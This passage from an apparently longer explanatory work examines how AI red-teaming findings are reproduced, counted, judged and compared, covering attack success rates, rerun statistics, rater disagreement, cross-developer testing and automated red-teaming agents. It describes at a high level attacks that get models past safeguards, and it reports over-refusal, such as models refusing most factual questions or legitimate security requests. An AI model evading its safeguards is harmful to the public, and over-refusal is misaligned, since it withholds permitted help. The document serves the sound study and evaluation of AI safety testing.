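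The second team may also be sending a different input without knowing it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model's input can include hidden instructions from the developer (the *system prompt*), memories of earlier conversations and documents that the software has retrieved. If the developer has since told the model to refer voters to an official website, the lawyer's question will look the same on the screen, but the model will also receive the new instruction. The developer may also have added a filter that blocks certain replies.

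Sometimes a second team can't get the model that was tested. Experts often test versions that the public never uses. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions without safeguards are generally non-standard and may take separate technical work to provide, so a second team would need the developer's help to begin. Developers also replace models after release. If the current version gives the right deadline, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the original answer may have been a rare accident. The team needs access to the old version to find out which.

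A team that controlled the model, its full input and the server could repeat even the random draws. It would then get the same wrong deadline every time, even if the model normally gives that deadline in only one of 10,000 conversations. An exact replay can therefore confirm that a transcript is genuine, but it can't show how often users would see the fault.

### How many reruns does a check need?

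To estimate how often the fault occurs, the team must let the draws vary and count the failures. Suppose the lawyer tried her prompt once and the model failed. The 95% interval for the elicitation rate then runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the rate were below 2.5%, the chance of a failure on a single try would also be below 2.5%, but a model that always failed would be certain to produce this result.

Even the lower limit is too high if she tried many prompts and reported only the one that failed. Suppose she sends 80 different prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of failure. She has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the prompt she reports will have a failure rate of 1%, which is below the interval. If she had instead sent a single prompt 20 times and seen one failure, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%. The transcript of the failure could look the same in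 all three cases.

If another team reruns the prompt ten times and the true failure rate is 5%, it has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. It needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| True rate | Chance that ten reruns show no failure | Reruns for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

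A program can send the same prompt 59 times in minutes, and anyone who knows the correct date can check the deadlines in the replies. A laboratory protocol is much harder to check. If an expert needed half an hour for each protocol, checking 59 replies would take her almost 30 hours.

For a long conversation, the team also has to decide what to rerun. It can load the lawyer's whole conversation up to her last prompt, including the model's earlier replies, and ask only for a new final reply. Or it can start a new conversation and send her prompts in order. Suppose only one new conversation in ten reaches the point where she asked her last question, and the model then gives the wrong deadline half of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the team needs five reruns with the first method and 59 with the second. The first method is better for confirming that the fault exists,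 and the second is closer to what users would experience. In a new conversation, though, the lawyer's later prompts may no longer make sense, because she wrote them in answer to different replies.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer checks a repair. If the wrong deadline appeared 5% of the time and the repair had no effect, ten reruns would still show no error 60% of the time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations track each problem until they have verified that the repair causes no new ones, but for a rare fault, even verifying that the old problem is gone can take dozens of reruns.

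### Could another team repeat the search?

A team that wants to repeat the lawyer's search, and not just her last prompt, needs a much fuller record.

| What to record | What a second team can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Test the same model, or recognise that the developer has changed it |
| Temperature, system prompt, active safeguards | Give the model the same input under the same conditions |
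| Full transcript | See which earlier turns led to the failure |
| Abandoned threads and repeated attempts | Estimate how often the method succeeds |
| Instructions to the testers | Look for the same harms |
| Hours spent and testers' backgrounds | Match the effort and expertise |
| Criteria for a failure | Apply the same standard |

Even with all of this, a second lawyer shouldn't expect to produce the same transcript. A fairer test is whether she finds the wrong deadline when given the same instructions and the same number of hours. One failed attempt would be weak evidence against the finding. If half of all comparable teams would find the fault, three teams chosen at random would still all miss it 12.5% of the time.

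Automated studies can come much closer to a full record. For their 2026 experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues published all five instruction templates in full and named every model. They also fixed the random seeds, ran most simulations at temperature zero and mainly used open-weight models, which other researchers can download, as attackers and targets. Human testers have no random seed to fix, but a developer could just as easily publish the instructions they were given and the model version they tested.

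Developers have usually published much less. In their 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that only three had shared specific examples of harmful behaviour. One of the three released its full dataset of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers. Organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for experts, and none gave the complete cost of an exercise. The reviewers suggest asking before an exercise whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce it.

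OpenAI's white paper by Ahmad and colleagues lists what a developer might disclose, including which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list omits the hours spent and, like the testers' usual write-ups, the number of attempts.

More recent documents are better in some respects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The developer named the rival model, described the expertise of two outside advisers, and acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory. However, the report mentions only one expert who scored the plans, so readers can't tell how much the scores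 would change with a different expert.

Uplift trials measure how much extra help people get from a model. They are more structured than open-ended red teaming, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that expert uplift trials are not standardised and that outsiders can't replicate them. The paper, written in July, counted Anthropic as the only company running expert uplift trials.

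Secrecy alone doesn't explain these gaps. Testers in conventional cybersecurity also handle dangerous information, yet *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes a strong reporting culture in that field, where testers and the organisation they are testing agree on goals, rules and reporting requirements. The paper argues that AI red teaming does not yet have the same commitment to reporting.

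### Would another expert call it a failure?

A second expert can check some findings by looking up the answer, such as whether the deadline the lawyer flagged is wrong under Ohio law. But the lawyer may also have reported that the model's tone would discourage a first-time voter, or rated the wrong deadline as a "high" risk, and other election lawyers could reasonably disagree with either judgement.

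In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far such judgements agree. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the same scales in a 90-minute session. Each then scored the same 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages, rating every reply on eight factors, from the severity of potential harm to empathy.

The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The usual minimum for fair agreement is 0.40. The psychiatrists scored 0.186 for the severity of harm, 0.161 for its likelihood and at most 0.295 for any factor. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention-deficit disorder.

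These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. If nearly all the replies deserve similar ratings, even small differences of opinion produce a low correlation. On average, individual ratings were only about half a point from the group's mean on a five-point scale.

But some of the disagreement was large and consistent. For example, when one psychiatrist gave a reply four points for making the model's limitations clear, another gave it two points in 96% of cases. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high marks only if the model explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the model didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Rerunning the prompt wouldn't resolve this, because the two would disagree about the new replies as well.

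Clearer criteria can greatly improve agreement between raters. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. All three clinicians agreed on about 75% of the ratings, and almost all of the others were two-to-one splits. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists.

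The two studies differ in more than the form. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between batches of conversations. The form also specified how to rate some disputed behaviour. A chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI counts as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm, so the clinicians didn't have to decide the question that divided the psychiatrists. A developer can use such a form to make its experts' judgements repeatable, but if the people who wrote the form chose the wrong standard, the experts may all make the same mistake.

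Neither study involved red teamers, and the experts rated replies to messages they hadn't written, but similar disagreements appear in other fields. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of AI-written research, two experts' ratings of overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point gap between the two systems. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI advances pose, so two of them might agree that a protocol is accurate but give the finding different risk levels.

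A developer could reduce the problem by asking its testers to record the factual error separately from their rating of its severity, and by having a second expert rate the severity without seeing the first rating. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people need more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models, so that second expert may become harder to find.

### What has to stay secret?

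If a biologist gets a model to produce usable help with a weapon, publishing the full transcript would give that help to anyone who read it. Publishing a conversation that gets past a model's safeguards could also let others use the same approach to get new harmful replies. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known technique could speed up misuse, and recommend strictly controlling who sees such findings. CSET adds that companies may also want to protect proprietary data and avoid revealing how they look for weaknesses.

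Software companies often solve this problem by delaying publication until they have repaired the fault, but that works less well here. Even if a repair stops one model from giving the harmful reply again, a published weapons protocol would remain just as useful to an attacker, and the same approach might still work on other companies' models.

However, these reasons apply mainly to the transcripts and the methods. Publishing the number of attempts, the hours spent, the model version and how often two experts agreed usually wouldn't help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that costs seem relatively safe to release, and that reports should identify significant risks that the testers knowingly left out. Listing those risks is more dangerous because it could show an attacker where nobody has looked, so for severe harms a developer might give the list only to regulators.

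Controlled sharing would let someone else check the dangerous part. The developer could keep a copy of the tested model and give a second team, perhaps at a government institute, supervised access to the model and the transcript. That team would rerun the prompts, have its own expert judge the replies and publish only the counts. The public would have to trust two organisations instead of one, which is an improvement only if the second can publish a result that the developer dislikes. The transcript could also leak from the second organisation.

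### When is one case enough?

One recording was enough to show that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice. If a second team had failed to get another, that wouldn't have refuted the finding. Somebody should still confirm that the recording came from the stated version of the model and that it does imitate the user.

One case can also justify a repair. If a fault could cause many deaths and is easy to fix, the developer should fix it without waiting for a precise estimate, whether the model fails once in twenty conversations or once in a million. For the voice imitation, OpenAI used the red-teaming data to build safeguards and automated tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voices, which let the company measure a problem it hadn't known to look for.

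The rate matters more when the repair would also make the model less useful. Suppose the engineers can stop the model from giving the wrong deadline only by making it refuse every question about voter registration. That may be sensible if the model misleads one voter in ten, but probably not if it misleads one in 100,000 and gives everyone else the right answer.

Counts make it easier to judge whether a second team has reproduced a finding. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed a test in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%, but a second team can still compare its own result with the first. Even if the second team saw no completions in ten attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If both teams had the same chance of success and recorded three completions between them, one team would have all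 three about 21% of the time.

Before filing her report, the lawyer could regenerate the model's final reply 59 times so that she can provide a count as well as a transcript. If three of the replies contained the wrong deadline, the interval for that final step would run from about 1% to 14%.

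## Can findings show that one model is safer than another?

Suppose an Ohio county is choosing between two models for a chatbot on its election website. Model A's developer has published twelve red-team findings about voting information, and model B's developer has published five. Model B could still have the higher rate of findings. If testers ran 800 threads with model A and 100 with model B, they had a finding in 1.5% of the threads with model A and in 5% of those with model B (counting one finding per thread).

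Even these rates can't show which model is safer, because the two campaigns may have been run very differently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* lists manual exercises with fewer than 100 participants and others with 1,000 or more, some working alone and some in teams. Instructions also differ, and their wording can change how often attacks succeed. One developer may have supplied a version of its model without safeguards. One team may report every vague answer as a "low" risk, while the other reports only clear errors.

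The testers also ask each model different questions, because they adapt to its answers. If model A gives an unsure answer about provisional ballots, the election lawyer stays on the subject and may file four findings about what is really one weakness. She moves on to registration when model B gives a confident answer, and never asks the question it would have got wrong. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is hard to compare the safety of different systems objectively, because developers may use different techniques to test for the same threat, or apply the same technique differently.

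A test by the security company SPLX shows how much one condition can matter. It ran the same tests on GPT-5 and GPT-4o under three system prompts and gave each combination an overall score, where higher is better:

| System prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 |
| Basic | 57 | 81 |
| Hardened | 55 | 97 |

GPT-4o did better under all three conditions. But someone who compared one team's result for GPT-4o with no system prompt (29) to another team's result for GPT-5 with a basic one (57) would conclude that GPT-5 did better.

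### What does an attack success rate measure?

The claim that model B is safer also covers threads that nobody ran. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft therefore treat an observed attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, α. To define α, a developer has to specify which replies count as a success, the attackers' goals and how common each one is, and the conditions they work under, such as their access and resources. For the county's chatbot, a success might be any reply that gives a wrong deadline under Ohio law, the goals might follow the mix of questions that voters send, and the conditions might allow one question through the public website.

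Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each observed rate accurately measures its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a medical trial. Comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one would be incoherent however many patients the trial enrolled.

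Giving two models the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained the newer model on the test questions, the two scores no longer measure the same thing. The tests also don't always have to be identical. A team can use different questions in English and Somali, as long as it defines a wrong answer the same way in both.

Comparisons between topics need similar care. If a model fails on 10% of prompts about deadlines and 30% of prompts about partisan slant, the testers may simply have written harder prompts about slant.

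### One attempt or the best of ten?

If a model has a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer each time a tester sends a prompt, the success rate is 10% when she sends each prompt once. If she sends each prompt ten times and counts it as a success when any reply is wrong, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two testers could report 10% and 65% for the same model without either making a mistake.

Using the same number of attempts for both models removes this mismatch, but the number they choose can still decide which model looks safer:

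| | How it fails | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% of the time on every prompt | 10% | 65% |
| Model B | Always on 20% of prompts, never on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Model A is safer for voters who each ask one question, while model B is safer against someone who keeps trying. VentureBeat draws a similar distinction between a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each and government hackers who try thousands of variations on one target.

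Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%, measured success differently for each. For the method with the 89% rate, the original researchers generated 392 replies to each prompt and judged the most promising one. For the other method, they generated and judged a single reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

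To see how much the method of counting successes mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They collected 49 replies to each prompt from each model under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, such as temperature. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made the replies more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. A 2% chance of success per reply gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

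They also sent 160 prompts from another study to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any special attack, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had a reported success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent strength may have come from repetition.

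Experts rarely send a prompt 392 times, but the same ambiguity affects their results. One developer may count every thread as a trial. Another may give each seed to ten experts and count the seed as a failure if any of them gets a wrong answer. If each expert independently has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, the second developer will again report 65%.

### Does the judge treat both models alike?

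Let *h* be the share of real failures that a judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly marks as failures. If the true failure rate is α, the observed rate will on average be

*h*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies. A developer therefore has to check both kinds of error separately for each model, because the difference doesn't show up in the judge's overall accuracy.

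Changing how attacks are judged can reverse which model appears safer. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, one attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a program with fixed rules judged the replies. When ChatGPT judged them, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Human judges may have the same problem. An election lawyer who checks fluent answers less carefully than clumsy ones will miss more of the fluent model's mistakes.

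A comparison of models can mislead if its prompts are wrongly classed as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that another study had classed as harmful under OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered all ten would look much less safe than one that refused them, though it might only be more helpful.

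### How large a difference can a campaign detect?

Even when the test conditions match and the judge makes no mistakes, a small campaign can rank two models in the wrong order by chance. Suppose an expert runs 20 threads with each model and finds three failures with model A and one with model B. If the models were equally likely to fail, chance alone would split the four failures three to one, in either direction, about 50% of the time, and four to nil about 11% of the time. Adding these probabilities gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.6 (Fisher's exact test), so the result is hardly evidence of a difference.

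If the true rates were 15% and 5%, the expert would need about 160 threads with each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. At half an hour per thread, the 320 threads would take her four weeks. To distinguish rates of 1% and 0.5%, she would need about 5,000 threads with each model, which would take ten experts more than 12 weeks. These numbers assume independent threads, so the real requirements are probably higher.

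### What would a fairer comparison cost?

Experts differ greatly in what they find, as they did in the university network contest. A developer can remove much of this variation by having the same experts test both models, but they will learn from the first model they test. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each fails in 30% of an expert's threads if she tests it first and 45% if she tests it second. If every expert starts with A, B will look 15 percentage points worse. If half start with each model, both will average 37.5%.

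Testing the models in random order can't remove all bias from the comparison. A tester may learn from a permissive model which approaches work and then use them successfully against the stricter one, but she learns much less if she tests the stricter model first. This would make the stricter model look worse than it is. The developer could instead assign a separate group of experts to each model, but it would need more people to average out the differences in skill.

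The experts also shouldn't know which model they are testing. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study of answer quality rather than red teaming, had each participant rate 620 replies from ten models without seeing the models' names, in an order chosen to spread fatigue evenly across the models. This took them two to four weeks. Red teamers would need much longer because they also have to hold the conversations. At half an hour per thread, 620 threads would take one expert nearly eight weeks. Hiding a model's identity also means testers can't use its usual interface, and an experienced tester may recognise the model's style anyway.

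Another option is to give both models the same seeds and let the experts follow up freely. This keeps the freedom that makes experts useful, and differences in the follow-up questions should average out over enough threads. But the choice of seeds can favour one model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of seeds, and a team collects 20 seeds that always make model A fail. If model B's weaknesses are unrelated, it will fail on only about one of the 20 and look far safer, even though the models are equally safe. The team could take equal numbers of seeds from tests of both models, but this doubles the work of finding them. It could also write the seeds before testing either model, but those seeds might miss weaknesses that only testing would reveal.

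In shared grading, several experts assess both models' replies by the same criteria. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, experts assessed each attack plan four to six times without knowing whether its writer had used a model. If four graders each spent fifteen minutes on each of the 320 threads in the example above, grading would take 320 hours in total, twice as long as the testing.

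Experts can grade at this scale if someone pays for it. For *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of six models on business decisions, experts spent more than 4,000 hours on evaluation, or about 1.6 hours for each of the 2,478 answers. An AI judge would have been cheaper, but its grades differed from the experts'. On a checklist of required points, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.5 percentage points when experts graded the answers and by 9.9 when the AI judge did.

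Spending equal hours on each model is easy to arrange but doesn't guarantee that both are tested equally. If one model's replies take twice as long to read, an expert may finish 40 threads with it instead of 80 and find fewer faults for that reason alone. Running the same number of threads with each model avoids this problem but makes the campaign longer. Neither approach compensates for a tester who knows one model much better than the other.

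### When two developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Most of the tests were automated, but one of OpenAI's used conversations written by human red teamers. The red teamers had found these prompts while working with particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them unchanged on the others (OpenAI, 2025). Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI considered unsurprising because the prompts targeted its own models. The Claude models may have had other weaknesses that the red teamers never looked for.

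The scoring could also count a sensible reply as a failure. In one conversation, the models were told to speak only in poems, and the user described a friend's apparent allergic reaction. Every model abandoned the poetry and gave plain emergency advice. The scoring counted this as a failure to follow instructions, although OpenAI regarded it as the right behaviour.

OpenAI separately tested resistance to harmful requests, using 60 questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of the gap. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker after allowing for such errors.

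*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the set-up was unfamiliar. The transcripts given to the judge, a Claude model, didn't name the model being scored unless that model identified itself. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute scores meaningless because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seeds, but say that clear differences between models generally reflected real differences in behaviour.

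Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. This agreement is fairly convincing because they used different seeds, software and judges. The ranking of o3 and the Claude models was less stable. In many of Anthropic's tests o3 did better, but it showed no advantage when a different automated tester investigated each model 50 times.

"Safer" also meant different things in different tests. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. A voter who asks about a deadline several weeks away might prefer a refusal to a wrong date, since she has time to look it up. If the polls close in an hour, a refusal could keep her from voting, just as a wrong answer could.

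### Comparisons that involve experts

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3. This test came much closer to the fair design described above, because each prompt went to both models at once and the testers saw the two replies without the models' names. They rated GPT-5 as safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

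Such a narrow interval would require about 4,450 independent ratings by the usual formula, or nearly 180 per tester. Ratings by the same person aren't independent, so a different group of 25 experts could well produce a result outside the interval. Sending both models the same prompts also makes testing less adaptive, because a follow-up that suits one model's reply may not suit the other's.

The 65.1% also measures only how often testers preferred GPT-5. They could have preferred it just as often if both models had refused every dangerous request, or if both had given usable help. OpenAI says the result came partly from how much detail the models gave, which is reasonable to compare in advice on planning an attack but doesn't show how often either model gave dangerous advice.

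The same system card reports a qualitative ranking by Microsoft's red team, which used automated tests and more than 70 experts across 18 kinds of harm. The team judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in areas such as cyberattacks and violent content, but said GPT-5 could respond better to some people in emotional distress, a weakness that a single overall rank would not have shown.

By 2026, companies were also using prompts written by people to compare models from different developers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. The company sent 1,849 such prompts to six models and used an AI to judge the replies. The worst model, which had open weights, gave harmful help on 44% of the prompts. All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

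Sampling error can't explain the gap between 44% and 1%, and a judge would have to be extremely biased to produce it. On these prompts, the open-weight model was clearly more likely to help attackers. But the test can't reliably rank the best two models, which each had at most 18 failures. If one had failed on six prompts and the other on twelve different ones, the p-value would be about 0.24. Each prompt was also a single message, so the results don't show which model would keep refusing longest if an expert followed up. Oathout and colleagues add that refusing a legitimate request is also a failure, because most people who ask for help with security are defending a system. A ranking based only on harmful replies would put a model that refused everything first.

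### Was ranking ever the purpose?

Many red teamers could fairly say that they never set out to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof" that a behaviour can occur. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim of red teaming as going beyond model safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems. A flaw in how one product connects a model to a search engine, for example, does little to show whether that model is safer than another.

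Buyers and regulators still use red-teaming results to compare models. Feffer and colleagues observed in 2024 that regulators and practitioners treated red teaming as a key part of their strategies, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of high-risk models to share their red-teaming results with the government. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, pointed out that people discussed such results much more than how testers had obtained them. She added that the isolated failures experts find don't necessarily reveal much about a model's safety in most real use.

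Business readers get mixed messages. VentureBeat presented the exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to help companies choose a model, although both developers had warned against precise comparisons. Its later article on system cards compared four sets of models on 16 features, then warned that the developers had tested different things, allowed different numbers of attempts and defined success differently. It advised buyers to ask which test matches the threats they face instead of which model is safer.

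Developers are partly responsible for the confusion. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that one aim of each red-teaming campaign was to provide "strong quantitative comparisons to previous models". Developers who claim to offer such comparisons should publish the number of attempts, the testing conditions and the judge's error rate for each model.

The Ohio county still has to choose a chatbot. It could take 50 questions from its own records, send each one three times to both models, and ask an election lawyer to grade the 300 replies without knowing which model wrote them. At two minutes per reply, grading would take her ten hours. She would probably notice any large difference in everyday accuracy, but she wouldn't learn which model gives worse answers eight turns into a conversation.

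## Which limits do automation and larger crowds remove?

An election lawyer would need ten hours to grade the Ohio county's 300 replies and would have to start again whenever either developer released a new version. Developers can save expert time by turning experts' questions into fixed tests, having AI agents hold the conversations, or inviting the public to take part.

### Turning expert questions into a fixed test

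In 2024, Anthropic used its election experts' work to build a much larger test. Staff looked through the experts' findings for patterns in the model's behaviour, then gave a language model a few expert-written questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. People reviewed a sample of the new questions and consulted the experts when the check required knowledge of election rules.

One of these tests had more than 700 questions about running elections in the EU. Reviewers checked a random sample of 64 and found 89% of them generally relevant to the experts' original work. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the irrelevant share runs from about 4% to 21%, or roughly 30 to 150 of the 700 questions. Anthropic acknowledges that irrelevant questions add noise and relies on the large number of questions to offset it. But adding more questions doesn't remove the bias if the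 irrelevant ones are also easier. If 89% of the questions are relevant, and a model fails on 10% of those and none of the others, the measured failure rate will be 8.9% however many questions the test has.

Automation makes testing much faster. A program can ask several versions of a model the same hundreds of questions in minutes. Anthropic used this method to test a fix, a system prompt instruction that told the model its knowledge cutoff date. It compared the older Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, both with and without the system prompt, and reported a 47.2% improvement in how well the model mentioned its cutoff date where appropriate. Testing Claude 3 Opus without the prompt helps separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of a newer model.

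The test of a second fix was less conclusive. Anthropic had trained Claude 3 Opus to refer people to authoritative sources, and it did so 10.4% more often than Claude 2 on the same questions. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the extra training caused the improvement.

A fixed test also leaves out follow-up questions. If the model answers the Ohio question with a vague remark about provisional ballots, the program sends the next question on its list. The lawyer in the earlier example found the outdated deadline only after several turns, and no list of opening questions would have led her to it.

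Experts can't read every reply. Three versions of a model produce 2,100 replies to 700 questions, which a lawyer would need 70 hours to read at two minutes each. A program therefore has to grade most of them. It can easily check whether a reply mentions a cutoff date, but not whether the tone would discourage a first-time voter.

The new questions are also likely to have the same gaps as the old ones, because the language model imitates the examples it receives. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), which draws on more than 17,000 messages from people who built, reviewed or used educational chatbots, suggests that such gaps can be large. The educators' test messages covered 91% of the ordinary kinds of use that later appeared, but only 26% of the adversarial ones, such as attempts to have the chatbot write an assignment. Teachers tended to write as cooperative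 students, so expanding their messages tenfold would mostly produce more cooperative messages. The paper recommends taking the adversarial categories from records of earlier users' behavior.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) similarly describes a test with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful requests and half are legitimate ones, so that the test doesn't reward a model for refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, equivalent to one bad reply in 600.

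These scores are so high that the test can hardly show whether the next model is better. By the rule of three, a model that handles 300 harmful requests without a failure could still fail on up to 1% of requests of the same kind. The models did worse in simulated multi-turn conversations about influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The different subject, rather than the extra turns, may explain the lower scores, but a developer who ran only the 600 single prompts would have missed these failures.

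In another test, Anthropic asked more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three wordings, and recorded whether the model searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. A program can easily count searches, but a model that searches can still give a voter the wrong deadline.

### Agents that hold the whole conversation

An AI agent can ask follow-up questions, so it keeps some of the adaptability that a fixed test loses. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one person used an agent from the security firm Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. At half an hour per attack, an expert would need more than eight working weeks to run the same number manually.

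The attacks succeeded 85% of the time, but Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so this result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The three hours also covered only 68 goals and three types of attack. A full assessment takes days, which is still much less time than a person would need.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft turned to automation because its growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. A developer in that position may accept shallower testing of each product to avoid leaving some untested.

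Automation also increases depth, but by much less than it increases speed. If every attack were one thread in the Ohio example, an agent working at Dreadnode's pace would finish the eight-turn tree of 6,561 threads in 29 hours. The twelve-turn tree would take it more than three months, even if the longer conversations took no extra time. A hundred agents could finish it in a day. Because each turn triples the number of threads, a hundredfold increase in speed adds about four turns at the same coverage, which is far more than a developer could add by hiring.

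### Do agents spend the extra time well?

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unguided generator still concentrates on a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy and leaves many others unexplored. Human experts narrow their coverage in much the same way when they keep playing settled, English-speaking voters.

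*AutoRedClaw* addresses this by keeping a running count of the samples in each combination and steering the generator towards those with the fewest. A developer could do the same with the earlier table of harms, languages and voters. The agent could fill all 20 Somali cells overnight, but someone who reads Somali and knows Ohio's election rules would still have to check at least some of the replies.

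Training can further narrow the range of harms an automated attacker elicits. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained on the verdicts of a typical content-safety judge may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the judge can detect other harms. They add that such judges are likely to miss newer problems, such as malicious code, because they were trained on few examples of them. A campaign that used one of these judges could report no successful attacks for a harm that the judge can't recognise.

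AI judges are also least reliable in the fields where developers most need experts. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a language model can usually recognise hate speech, but its judgements are less dependable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Experts can check a judge on a sample in much less time than they would need to label everything themselves. For *AutoRed* (2025), three human experts labelled 200 samples from each of two datasets, one of which had about 7,000 prompts. A specialised safety model agreed closely with the experts' majority vote, while several smaller general models agreed much less. The same check on biological protocols would need biologists, who might disagree with one another.

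*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that several independent AI checks clear low-risk replies and send doubtful or high-risk ones to clinicians. If the checks sent a tenth of 674 replies to a clinician who spent fifteen minutes on each, she would finish in about 17 hours, compared with almost 170 for the whole set. But she would never see a dangerous reply that all the checks had cleared, so she should also read a random sample of the cleared replies.

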